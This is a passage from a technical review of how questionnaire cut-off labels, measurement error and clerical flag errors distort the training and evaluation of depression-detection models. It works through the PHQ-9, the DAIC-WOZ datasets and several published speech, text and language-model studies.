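Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any signal strength κ, a model's excess error on true labels is at most the share of patients whose signal strength is κ or less, plus the model's excess error on noisy labels divided by κ. In the normal example, the signal strength is never below 0.85, so the first term is zero if κ is just under that value. A model that is two percentage points worse than the best possible on noisy labels is then at most 2.4 points worse on true ones. The flip rates in the table add up to as much as 36%. Under Im and Grigas's theorem,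 that total would permit a worst-case floor of about 2.2 points, but the normal example has no floor.

If the noise moves the halfway point, the developer needs information from outside the labels. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, propose trusting the more likely label only when its probability passes a threshold set by the maximum flip rate. If no flip rate exceeds 30%, for example, patients with less than a 35% chance of a positive label are more likely to be truly negative, and those with more than a 65% chance are more likely to be truly positive. Experts would then relabel a random sample of the patients in between. The method assumes that the experts always choose the more likely true category, which is a strong assumption for depression, given how often clinicians disagreed in the DSM-5 field trials.

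### The separate cost of having only two categories

Even a label without any error leaves out how far each person is from the cut-off. The classic source on this loss is Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*. If a predictor and a score are jointly normal, turning the score into two categories multiplies their correlation by

*h* / √(*k*(1 − *k*))

where *k* is the share of people in one of the categories and *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. At the median, this is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80. If 10% of people are positive, it is 0.1755/0.3, or 0.585.

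Cohen translates these factors into sample sizes. With a true correlation of 0.30, a study of 80 people with graded scores has a 78% chance of finding a statistically significant result. A median split lowers the chance to 57%, the same as using graded scores with only 50 people. For an 80% chance, a study needs 84 people with graded scores or 133 with a median split, which is 58% more. With a cut-off one standard deviation from the mean, it needs about 130% more.

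Cohen stresses that this loss is separate from the effect of measurement error, which multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability. The table therefore multiplies the two factors together, for a reliability of 0.85 and a weak predictor that would require 1,000 people if the scores were graded and free of error.

| What the developer trains on | Correlation multiplied by | People needed |
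|---|---|---|
| Graded true score | 1 | 1,000 |
| Graded observed score | 0.92 | 1,180 |
| True label, median cut-off | 0.80 | 1,570 |
| Observed label, median cut-off | 0.74 | 1,850 |
| True label, 10% positive | 0.585 | 2,920 |
| Observed label, 10% positive | 0.54 | 3,440 |

Dichotomising the scores increases the required sample size much more than measurement error does here. With a 10% cut-off, removing the error from the labels would reduce the required sample by only about 15%, whereas training on the graded observed scores would in principle reduce it by about two-thirds. A developer would therefore need about two and a half times as many people with perfectly correct labels as with graded scores that contain the usual amount of error.

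A larger sample can make up for the information lost by dichotomisation, but it cannot correct the bias caused by label error. With 3,440 people instead of 1,000, the developer in the last row could detect the predictor as reliably as with graded true scores, though the model's probabilities would still be too close to one half.

The figures for a normal distribution probably overstate the loss for the PHQ-9 in a general population, where scores are closer to exponentially distributed. If the predictor rises or falls in a straight line with the score, dichotomising an exponential distribution with 10% positive multiplies the correlation by 0.77, compared with 0.585 for a normal distribution. The required sample then rises by about 70% instead of nearly tripling. The loss is smaller because the few people with very high scores account for much of the variation, and the label still separates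 them from those below the cut-off.

Researchers do not seem to make up fully for the information lost by recording outcomes as yes or no. Erik and two colleagues examined 21,435 randomised trials in the Cochrane database, of which 66% had a yes-or-no outcome. The trials with yes-or-no outcomes had larger samples on average than those with numerical outcomes, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The comparison is rough, since some outcomes, such as death, really are yes or no, and the two sets of trials may have studied different treatments.

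The information lost by dichotomising an outcome can cause a prediction model to miss a real risk factor. *The Cost of Binarizing Survival Outcomes in Clinical Prognostic Modeling* (2026) describes models of head and neck cancer that predicted whether patients survived past two years. Among patients who had radiotherapy, these models did not select smoking, although heavier smokers are known to have progressively worse survival. A method that used the full survival times selected smoking in every repeated sample drawn from the data. Dichotomisation may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two-year outcome also meant the researchers had to exclude patients whose follow-up ended too early.

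## How wrong labels distort measured performance

When developers test a model on labels from the same questionnaire and cut-off as the training labels, some correct predictions count as mistakes. This noticeably lowers the measured performance of an excellent model but hardly affects that of a mediocre one. Two common features of test sets can instead make a model look better than it is.

### The ceiling for a perfect model

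Suppose a model outputs every patient's true score exactly, but the labels come from observed questionnaire scores. The model agrees with the label whenever the true and observed scores are on the same side of the cut-off, so its measured accuracy equals the questionnaire's classification accuracy. If scores are normally distributed and the cut-off is at the median, that accuracy is about 87% at a reliability of 0.85 and 82% at 0.70.

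For the AUC, the question is how often a random person with a positive label has a higher true score than a random person with a negative one. The answer is

AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(√reliability / √2)

The √2 comes from comparing two people's true scores, because their difference has twice the variance of a single true score. With a reliability of 1, the arcsine is π/4 and the AUC is 1. With a reliability of 0.85, a perfect model has a measured AUC of 0.95.

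The same formula works for imperfect models if √reliability is multiplied by the correlation between the model's output and the true score.

| Model's correlation with the true score | AUC with true labels | AUC with labels of reliability 0.85 | AUC with labels of reliability 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

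A model with a correlation of 0.6 loses only about 0.02 in AUC at a reliability of 0.85, because most of the wrong labels belong to people near the cut-off, and the model can't distinguish people just above the cut-off from people just below it anyway. This loss is smaller than the sampling error in most tests. With 500 people, half of them positive, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.76 extends about 0.04 in each direction.

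Errors scattered at random would do more damage. If *a* is the share of positive labels that are wrong and *b* the share of negative labels that are wrong, then

measured AUC − ½ = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUC − ½)

At a reliability of 0.85, 12.7% of the labels are wrong. If the same number of errors occurred regardless of people's scores, the perfect model's AUC would be 0.87 instead of 0.95, and the AUC of the model with a correlation of 0.6 would be 0.71 instead of 0.76.

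Test-label errors near the cut-off cannot explain most weak results. A model with a measured AUC of 0.70 would reach about 0.72 with error-free labels if the PHQ-9's reliability is 0.85, and about 0.74 if it is 0.70. A perfect model would score 0.70 only if the reliability were about 0.19, which is far below any estimate for the questionnaire.

### Sensitivity and calibration suffer more

With a cut-off in the upper tail, the ceiling on the AUC is higher, but the ceiling on sensitivity can be low. In the earlier population of 10,000, a perfect model would flag the 822 people whose true scores are above the cut-off. Only 645 of them have positive labels, so the other 22% would count as false positives. The model would also seem to miss 355 of the 1,000 people with positive labels, for a measured sensitivity of 65%. Its accuracy would still be 94.7% and its AUC about 0.97.

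Calibration can mislead a developer who is choosing between two models. In the earlier example of flattened probabilities, some patients have a true risk of 6.7% but a 10.2% chance of a positive label. A model that correctly predicted 6.7% for these patients would seem to underestimate their risk. A model that had learned the noisy labels would predict 10.2% and look perfectly calibrated, so the developer would probably choose it.

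### The E2P Simulator's larger correction

Some published corrections for measurement error are much larger than the losses in the table. Karvelis and Diaconescu's E2P Simulator is a free web tool that converts a reported effect into measures such as the AUC and estimates what those measures would be without measurement error. *Evaluating biomarkers and prediction models with E2P Simulator* (2026) demonstrates the tool on a hypothetical cognitive test for depression. People diagnosed with depression differ from healthy controls on the test by 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which corresponds to an AUC of 0.71.

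The correction comes from Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, and amounts to

observed *d* = true *d* × √(reliability of the test × sin(πκ/2))

where κ is the kappa for agreement between clinicians. The sine turns kappa into the reliability of a continuous score that supposedly underlies the diagnosis. It is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for how often two administrations disagree, so the tool in effect treats a diagnosis as a questionnaire with a cut-off at the median.

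The example uses a reliability of 0.43 for the diagnosis, converted from the kappa of 0.28 in the DSM-5 field trials, and a reliability of 0.6 for the cognitive test. With these values, the formula gives a true effect of 1.58 and an AUC of 0.87. Applying it to one source of error at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Error removed | Cohen's *d* | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.71 |
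| From the cognitive test only | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| From the diagnosis only | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| From both | 1.58 | 0.87 |

If the labels came from a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.85, removing their error would raise the AUC only from 0.71 to 0.73. The correction in the published example is large because that example assumes very unreliable diagnoses and an unreliable test. *A standard for test reliability in group research* makes a similar point about group comparisons, where raising reliability above 0.80 has only a limited effect.

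Error in the diagnosis makes the test look less accurate than it is, while error in the test itself reduces its real accuracy, because future patients will take the same imprecise test. With perfect diagnoses, the developer would therefore find an AUC of 0.81, and reaching 0.87 would require a more precise test.

A kappa of 0.28 is probably too low for this example. Many of the field trial patients had other disorders with similar symptoms, and clinicians would probably agree more often if they only had to tell depressed patients from healthy volunteers. The conversion from kappa to reliability is exact only if half the people have the diagnosis. If 10% had it, a kappa of 0.28 would correspond to a reliability of about 0.54 instead of 0.43.

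Even the corrected test would have limited use in screening. The example assumes that 8% of people have depression and that a clinic acts on any risk above 15%. At its observed performance, the test would miss 69% of cases, and 78% of its positive results would be false. With all measurement error removed, it would still miss 37% of cases, and 66% of its positive results would be false.

In the same paper's example of predicting who will respond to antidepressants, correcting for error in the outcome makes almost no difference. Brain scans and other measures explain about 20% of the variation in improvement, which is a correlation of 0.45. The paper assumes a reliability of 0.4 for the scans and 0.94 for the Hamilton scale, which measures improvement. Removing error from the outcome alone would raise the correlation to 0.46, and removing it from the scans as well would raise it to 0.73. But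 0.94 is probably too high here, because improvement is the difference between two scores that both contain error.

Karvelis and Diaconescu checked the square-root rule with simulated data, including groups formed by labelling the 10% of people with the worst symptoms as patients. Adding error to the symptom score shrank the difference between the groups much as adding error to the task score did. The rule was accurate when the true correlation between symptoms and task performance was 0.5. It was less accurate at 0.9, because splitting people by a score so closely related to performance makes the task scores within each group less normally distributed.

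### Correcting a model's results for misclassification

Quantitative bias analysis is another way to estimate what a model's results would have been without measurement error. The analyst assumes plausible error rates for a variable and uses them to estimate the correct data. In *Addressing Measurement Error in Random Forests using Quantitative Bias Analysis*, Jiang, Gradus and colleagues applied this method to random forests, which combine many decision trees. Using an American mental health survey from 2001 to 2003, they examined how misclassified predictors affected accuracy, sensitivity and the apparent importance of each variable. They then simulated datasets with known correct answers. Misclassification distorted the results, and bias analysis could recover the correct ones.

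The survey part of that study concerned errors in the predictors, but an analyst can use the same approach for labels. Suppose that a model flags 200 of 1,000 people, and that 110 of the 200 have positive PHQ-9 labels, compared with 160 of the other 800. The measured sensitivity is 110 out of 270, or 41%. If the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% against an interview, the number of people in each group who would be diagnosed is

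(number with positive labels − 0.15 × size of the group) / 0.70

By this estimate, about 114 of the 200 flagged people and 57 of the other 800 have the condition. The model's corrected sensitivity is 114 out of 171, or 67%.

The calculation assumes that labels are equally reliable for people the model flags and people it does not. Boundary noise violates this assumption because, among people who are truly positive, those the model flags are mislabelled less often than those it misses. An analyst who ignores this will overcorrect. For the example model with a correlation of 0.6, the formula for scattered errors would correct the measured AUC from 0.76 to 0.84, but the true AUC is 0.78.

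Misclassified training labels can also reduce a random forest's accuracy. *Supervised classification in the presence of misclassified training data*, a simulation with three groups, found that such errors affected random forests more than any other method tested, although random forests were still the most accurate.

### Reliability limits in brain-based prediction

In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) tested how much an unreliable outcome lowers the performance of models that predict behaviour from brain scans. They started with three outcomes that have a reliability of about 0.9, measured in roughly 550 adults. They added random noise to the outcomes, making 100 versions at each noise level, and predicted each version from how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together.

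| Outcome | Variance explained, original scores | Variance explained, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Total cognition | 23% | 12% |
| Crystallised cognition (mainly vocabulary and reading) | 22% | 10% |
| Grip strength | 19% | 10% |

Gell and colleagues report a reliability of about 0.6 for these noisy scores, but in this simulation they based that figure on the correlation between the noisy and original scores. Reliability usually means the correlation between two noisy versions. If each version has a correlation of 0.7 with the original, their correlation with each other is 0.49. By that definition, the variance explained halved at a reliability of about 0.45, as theory predicts for an outcome with an initial reliability of 0.9.

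The loss also looks larger when expressed as variance explained, because this is a squared correlation. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the true score, measuring that score with a reliability of 0.85 reduces the variance explained from 36% to 31%, a relative loss of 15%. The same measurement error lowers the AUC from 0.78 to 0.76.

Noise also made single results unpredictable. At one noise level, with a stated reliability of 0.46, the variance explained in grip strength ranged from 12% to slightly below zero, so the worst model did no better than guessing the average for everyone. Two research teams with equally noisy data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether brain scans can predict grip strength.

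Gell and colleagues also looked at real differences in reliability between tests. Across 36 measures in a study of young adults, more reliable measures were easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.62 between reliability and variance explained. The correlation was 0.65 across 17 measures in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 0.85 across 25 measures in a study of American children. In the young adults, the models explained less than 2% of the variance in every measure with a reliability below 0.6. But this comparison was observational, and the most reliable measures, such as vocabulary and grip strength, may also have stronger links with the brain.

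Better measurement can sometimes make up for having far fewer participants. When Gell and colleagues predicted age in the UK Biobank, training on 652 people with a reliability of 0.81 explained about as much variance (15%) as training on the full set of 4,450 with a reliability of 0.49 (14%).

All these outcomes were graded scores rather than categories, so the study does not measure the effect of a cut-off. It does support the view that only quite low reliability hides a strong relationship. A PHQ-9 reliability of about 0.84 is well above the levels at which Gell and colleagues found the largest losses.

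### Features that share the questionnaire's error

Unlike in the cases so far, a model's features are often related to the error in the label when patients answer several questionnaires at one sitting. If Ruth had also filled in a sleep questionnaire on the day of her PHQ-9, her two bad nights would probably have raised both scores. A model that used her sleep score might then predict a positive label and be counted as correct, although her true score was below the cut-off.

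With normal scores, the correlation between the model's output and the observed score is

*r* × √reliability + *e* × √(1 − reliability)

where *r* is the output's correlation with the true score and *e* is its correlation with the measurement error. In the earlier calculations *e* was zero. With an *r* of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.85, an *e* of only 0.12 is enough to cancel the whole loss from wrong labels. If *e* is 0.3, the measured AUC is 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the true categories.

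The effect is strongest when the features include some of the questions that produced the label. Given all nine PHQ-9 answers, a model can add them up and reach an AUC of 1, which beats the 0.95 of a model that knows everyone's true score. Using only some of the questions still inflates the result. Suppose that the nine questions are equally good, their errors are independent and the total has a reliability of 0.85. A model that adds up three of the answers would have these AUCs with a median cut-off:

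| Labels used for testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| From the same completed form | 0.93 |
| From the true scores | 0.89 |
| From a second, independent form | 0.85 |

The gap between the first and last rows is much larger than the usual loss from boundary noise. A developer could reveal it by testing the model on labels from another day, although some patients' depression would also have changed by then.

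Shared error is hard to separate from useful information in published models. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Wage Workers’ Suicidal Ideation* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.92 for a random forest that used depressive symptoms along with other variables, and 0.82 for one that used only working conditions. People with more depressive symptoms are more likely to think about suicide, so the difference may be largely genuine. But someone who understates symptoms may also deny suicidal thoughts, which would also make the two answers agree. Both AUCs come from the training data, on which random forests usually perform better than on new people.

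### Leaving out the borderline cases

Researchers sometimes remove uncertain cases before testing a model because the labels for those cases are the least trustworthy. The remaining labels are more accurate, but the remaining people are also easier to classify.

Suppose that a developer tests the model with a correlation of 0.6 and leaves out everyone whose observed score is within half a standard deviation of the median cut-off (2.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 5). This excludes about 38% of people. With a reliability of 0.85, the measured AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.84, although the model's AUC for the true categories in the whole population is only 0.78. Cleaner labels are not the main reason for the rise, because the same exclusion would increase the AUC from 0.78 to 0.87 even if the scores contained no error.

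In *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models recognise depression in tweets, using only tweets with confident labels. They started with 40,191 tweets that annotators had labelled for severity of depression, with a confidence score for each label. They kept 1,566 depressed tweets with scores above 0.95 and randomly chose the same number of confidently labelled non-depressed ones. The resulting 3,132 tweets were less than 8% of the collection. They also ignored the severity ratings to reduce disagreement further.

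Their aim was partly to examine how the models reasoned, and it makes sense to use tweets with fairly certain labels for that. But many of these tweets seem easy to classify. Words such as "depressed" or "depression" appear in 73% of the tweets labelled depressed and only 22% of the others, so a program that only searched for such words would classify 76% of the test set correctly. A model's accuracy on these tweets is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on more ambiguous ones. The labels are also annotators' judgements of single tweets rather than questionnaire scores, so the study illustrates this kind of selection but does not show how large its effect would be with PHQ-9 labels.

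Making the two groups equal in size also inflates some measures of performance. In this test set, 77% of the tweets that the word search flagged would be depressed. If only 8% of tweets were depressed and the search made errors at the same rates, the figure would be 23%.

Setting aside uncertain cases can be legitimate if the test itself identifies them. The E2P paper describes a blood test for signs of Alzheimer's disease in the brain. Of its results, 92% of positives and 97% of negatives were correct, but these figures leave out the roughly 20% of patients whose results fell between two thresholds and who would need a scan or a spinal fluid test. With the upper threshold alone, only about 81% of negative results would be correct. A clinic can use the two-threshold version because the blood result shows which patients need further testing. If a model's developer removed people by their PHQ-9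 scores, a clinic can't tell which new patients to set aside unless they also fill in the PHQ-9.

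## What published models labelled by a cut-off show

If label error is most frequent near the cut-off, models tested on cut-off labels should appear to make many of their mistakes there. Few papers give enough detail to check this. In the most informative one, two-thirds of the model's mistakes are on people in the two severity bands next to the cut-off, but the model would produce much the same pattern even if every label were right. Other published results include large errors far from the cut-off and labels that are wrong because of clerical mistakes.

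### How common these labels are

Researchers who build models to detect depression from speech, text or phone use often define "depressed" as a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or the PHQ-8. Many use two collections of interviews from the University of Southern California. DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews in which an animated interviewer, controlled by a person in another room, talked to adults who had already completed the PHQ-8. E-DAIC adds 86 later interviews with a fully automatic interviewer, for a total of 275. The university's documentation defines the yes-or-no label as a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more.

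Researchers still regularly use such labels. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) predicts a yes-or-no label for DAIC-WOZ participants. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) applies the cut-off of 10 to both English and Mandarin speakers. Outside speech research, Ahmed and Ahmed (2023), in *A Fast and Minimal System to Identify Depression Using Smartphones*, used a week of app activity to predict which of 100 Bangladeshi students scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9. They chose this cut-off because earlier studies had used it and because it was accurate in the 2001 validation study.

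Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, reviewed models that estimate depression from text. They accepted only clinicians' diagnoses and the PHQ-9 as labels, and 7 of their 15 models used the PHQ-9. This is not an estimate for the whole field, because of the 451 full texts they considered, they excluded 253 for using other labels, such as keyword matches or people's own statements that they were depressed, and 127 for relying on public datasets. Both groups probably include many more papers with cut-off labels, since other depression questionnaires also have cut-offs and DAIC-WOZ is a public dataset.

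In the review, the pooled correlation between predictions and labels was 0.69 for models with clinicians' diagnoses and 0.50 for models with PHQ-9 labels. Random error in the PHQ-9 could explain only part of the gap, because a reliability of 0.85 would reduce a correlation of 0.69 to roughly 0.63. The two groups of models also differed in other ways. All seven models of transcribed speech used clinicians' diagnoses, and so did five of the six deep learning models, which generally performed better. For six of the eight models with clinicians' diagnoses, about half the participants were depressed. The researchers may have recruited patients and healthy volunteers separately, which would leave few borderline cases.

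### Where one model's mistakes fall

In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to predict users' total PHQ-9 scores from the messages in their first week of conversations with Ash, an AI mental health tool. Users completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. The training data covered 3,111 users with real scores and 2,413 whose scores other models had estimated. All seven authors work for the company that makes Ash and hold shares in it.

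On 422 users held out of training, the model's predictions differed from the actual scores by 4 points on average, and the AUC at the cut-off of 10 was 0.88. The model was trained on graded scores, so the cut-off was used only in testing. Readers can work out from the paper's table of actual and predicted severity bands which users the model placed on the wrong side of 10.

| Actual PHQ-9 score | Users | Predicted on the wrong side of 10 | Share of the band | Average miss in points |
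|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 29 | 10 | 34% | 6.4 |
| 5–9 | 54 | 23 | 43% | 3.1 |
| 10–14 | 92 | 14 | 15% | 3.4 |
| 15–19 | 120 | 7 | 6% | 3.1 |
| 20–27 | 127 | 2 | 2% | 5.0 |
| All | 422 | 56 | 13% | 4.0 |

The two bands next to the cut-off contain 146 of the 422 users (35%) but account for 37 of the 56 mistakes (66%). The error rate is 25% in these bands and 7% in the others.

Boundary noise in the labels would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary prediction error. If the model's errors are roughly normal, an average miss of 4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. Someone who scored 12 would then have a 31% chance of a prediction below the cut-off, and someone who scored 17 would have a 7% chance, even if both scores were correct. In points, the model was more accurate for people who scored 5 to 14 than for people at either end of the scale, but its misclassifications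 cluster near the cut-off because a small miss there can change the category.

Some of the labels must be wrong too. The test set had about 15 users per point around the cut-off. With a standard error of measurement of 2.5 points, the earlier rule gives 0.8 × 2.5 × 15, or about 30 users whose observed and true scores are on opposite sides of the cut-off. These 30 may not all be among the 56 apparent mistakes, because if the model also puts one of them on the wrong side, its prediction matches the wrong label and counts as a success. The table mixes model error with label error, and separating them would require a second PHQ-9 or an interview for the same users.

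For the graded scores, a measurement error of 2.5 points would account for roughly a quarter of the squared prediction error if both errors are normal and independent. The rest would come from the model or from what people left out of their conversations.

### Predictions drawn towards the middle

Distance from the cut-off cannot explain all of the Ash results. People who scored 0 to 4 were further from the cut-off than people who scored 10 to 14, yet the model misclassified them more than twice as often. When a model has little information about someone, its best prediction is close to the average score of the people it was trained on. The average PHQ-9 score among Ash users was 16, so the model tended to predict scores that were too high for people with few symptoms.

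The same tendency produces the opposite mistakes in E-DAIC, where most people score below 10. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, trained a model of that name to predict the answers to all eight PHQ-8 questions from an interview and add them up. They tested it on 56 people, 21 of whom had scored 10 or more. The two models rank people about equally well but make different errors at the cut-off:

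| | Ash model | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test set who scored 10 or more | 80% | 38% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 59% |
| Specificity | 64% | 90% |

SIGMA's figures are averages over five training runs. When Tang and colleagues averaged the predictions of those runs, the model missed 10 of the 21 people, including three who had scored 16 to 19. Boundary noise is very unlikely to explain those three misses, because even with a standard error of 2.5 points, a person whose true score was at the cut-off would have less than a 1% chance of scoring 16 or more.

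A better explanation is that SIGMA's predictions covered too narrow a range. For each extra point on the questionnaire, the predicted score rose by only 0.67 points on average. Predictions were more than 2 points too low for people who scored 10 to 19 and 2.4 points too high for people who scored 0 to 4. Measurement error makes this problem look slightly worse than it is, because people with very high observed scores tend to have somewhat lower true scores. Dividing 0.67 by the PHQ-8's Cronbach's alpha in this dataset, 0.91, gives a slope of 0.74 against true scores, which is still well below 1.

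A lower threshold on the predictions would find more cases. Tang and colleagues chose a threshold using a separate group of 56 people, but that threshold did not improve the results in the test set. They note that a group this small cannot calibrate a threshold reliably.

A model can also rate everyone too high or too low. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026), 11 open language models rated the DAIC-WOZ interviews under different instructions and scoring rules, 880 combinations in all. In their typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80), but out of 100 people like those in the dataset, Qwen would flag 24 and Mistral would flag 80.

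Lin also found disagreement far from the cut-off. Among combinations with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of participants. For combinations that used the models' full range of answer probabilities, disagreement was 44% among people who had scored 0 to 4 and 33% among those who had scored 15 or more. When Lin made each combination flag the same number of people, disagreement fell to 9% in the lowest band but was still 25% in the highest, about the same as near the cut-off. Label error cannot have caused these disagreements, because Lin did not train the models on the labels. The models were fairly small and answered without written reasoning, so stronger ones might agree more often.

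### Scores that the conversations contradict

Tieleman and colleagues suspected that some of the PHQ-9 scores were wrong. They gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the conversations and questionnaire answers of 750 training users and asked it to classify each conversation as supporting the user's score, pointing to a clearly different severity, or inconclusive. It classified 76 conversations (10.1%) as contradicting the score. The researchers also counted users who gave the same answer to all nine questions, which can be a sign of careless responding.

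| PHQ-9 score | Users | Conversation contradicts the score | Same answer to every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 51 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
| 5–9 | 180 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| 10–14 | 178 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 15–19 | 167 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 20–27 | 174 | 7.5% | 13.2% |

Tieleman and colleagues describe both problems as most common in the lowest and highest bands. This is only partly right for contradictions, since the rate in the 5–9 band is almost three times the rate in the highest band. People who scored below 10 made up 31% of the sample but 71% of the contradicted cases.

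Random measurement error would not produce such a difference between the two bands next to the cut-off. Some users may have understated their symptoms on the form, as Ruth did, and then described them to Ash. The difference may also arise because people use a mental health tool to talk about their problems, so a transcript is more likely to contain evidence against a low score than against a high one. Some users may also have got worse during the week.

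The audit is poorly suited to finding misclassification near the cut-off. The instructions required evidence of a clearly different severity, and someone with a true score of 8 who scores 11 would rarely provide it. The low rate of contradiction among people who scored 10 to 14 is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right. The paper also reports no check of the model's judgements by human readers.

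Nine identical answers can add up only to 0, 9, 18 or 27, so nobody in the 10–14 band could have given them. The zero in that row is therefore not evidence of how carefully those users answered. The 11 users in the 5–9 band who gave identical answers must all have ticked "several days" nine times and scored 9, one point below the cut-off. If they answered carelessly, their labels are arbitrary. The 23 users who scored 27 may have been very depressed rather than careless.

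Another comparison of questionnaires with speech found much less disagreement. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) describes revised symptom scores for the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants, based on what they said in the interviews. The revised totals correlated at 0.985 with the originals, and only 6 people would have crossed the cut-off. But the annotators used the questionnaire answers as a reference, which would have pulled their scores towards the originals. By the earlier rule, random error in the PHQ-8 should put about 11 of the 189 on the opposite side of the cut-off from their true scores.

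### Wrong flags in the DAIC datasets

Some labels in the DAIC datasets are wrong because the yes-or-no flag that USC supplies for each participant does not match the participant's score. The best-known case is participant 409 in DAIC-WOZ, who scored 10 but has a negative flag. *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification* (2024) lists this among several errors in the dataset and describes correcting it by hand. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excludes the participant.

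E-DAIC has many more such errors. *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (Ali, Fouda and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 participants who scored 10 or more but had negative flags. Fifteen come from the original 189 interviews, although Lin found only one mismatch in the flags distributed for those interviews. Most of the errors therefore seem to have entered when the university compiled the larger dataset. Lin also found five mismatches among the 86 later interviews, which agrees with the list from Ali and colleagues.

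These 20 people are 7% of the participants but 23% of the 86 who scored 10 or more. Random measurement error should put a similar number, roughly 16 to 22, on the wrong side of the cut-off if the standard error is between 1.8 and 2.5 points. But random error moves people in both directions, while the clerical errors all turn positives into negatives, which lowers the apparent prevalence from 31% to 24%.

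Tang and colleagues and Lin avoided the problem by applying the cut-off to the scores, but not everyone seems to have noticed it. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) defines depression in E-DAIC as a score of 10 or more but reports about 3.2 healthy participants for each depressed one. The scores give 189 healthy and 86 depressed participants, or 2.2 to 1, while the uncorrected flags give 209 and 66, or 3.2 to 1. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025) lists the same 20 participants in its correction but swaps the totals, giving 189 depressed and 86 non-depressed.

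A model trained on the uncorrected flags would learn probabilities that are too low. If the flips are unrelated to the model's features, a person with a 60% chance of scoring 10 or more has only a 46% chance of a positive flag. A model that predicts the more likely flag would then call someone depressed only if their chance of scoring 10 or more was above 65%.

In a small test set, a few wrong flags can noticeably change the measured sensitivity. Take a test set like SIGMA's, with 21 positives and 35 negatives, and a model that correctly identifies 12 of the positives and 32 of the negatives. Its sensitivity is 57% and its specificity 91%. If some of the positives have negative flags, the measured sensitivity depends on whether the model had found those people:

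| Positives with a negative flag | Sensitivity if the model had missed them | Sensitivity if the model had found them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 44% |

Five is about the number to expect if the 20 errors were spread evenly over everyone who scored 10 or more. If the model had found three of the five and missed the other two, its sensitivity would hardly change (56%), but specificity would fall to 85%, because three correct predictions would count as false positives. Errors involving people right at the cut-off, like participant 409, would tend to make sensitivity look better than it is, because a model is more likely to miss these people than those with severe symptoms.

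In a test set this small, chance has a larger effect than a few wrong flags. With 12 of 21 positives found, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 37% to 76%. The test sets in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* are even smaller, with 6 depressed people in the English set and 5 in the Mandarin one, so a single missed case lowers sensitivity by 17 or 20 percentage points.

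Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, assessed 66 papers that predicted severity scores from the DAIC-WOZ dataset and found that only 20 reported results on a separate test set. The others reported results only on data that researchers often also use to choose between versions of a model, which tends to make performance look too good. At least 28 papers let the model use the interviewer's words, even though follow-up questions can reveal who is depressed. In at least six, parts of the same person's interview appeared in both the training and evaluation data. These flaws can raise measured performance, while label error usually lowers it, so high published performance is not evidence that the labels were accurate.

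## Experiments that change the label or the target

If wrong labels reduce a model's performance, changing the labels or what the model is trained to predict should improve it. Few studies isolate this effect, because most also changed something else. Some remedies seem not to have been tested directly in depression research, so the case for them rests on calculation.

### Training on the whole score

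Many developers already have the graded score and discard it. According to *U-Fair* (2025), most earlier models for detecting depression predict only the yes-or-no category. Some predict the total PHQ-8 score and apply the cut-off afterwards, and others predict both.

Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026), in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, trained models on whole scores. About 34,000 American adults completed the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire, then talked for about a minute on a neutral topic such as a favourite holiday. The training method, CORAL, learns every cut-off at once. The model gives each recording a single number, *v*, and converts it into 27 probabilities, one for each possible cut-off *k*:

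P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* + *b*ₖ)))

Training adjusts the model and the constants *b*ₖ so that these probabilities fit the observed scores. Someone who scored 9 counts as a yes for cut-offs 1 to 9 and a no for cut-offs 10 to 27.

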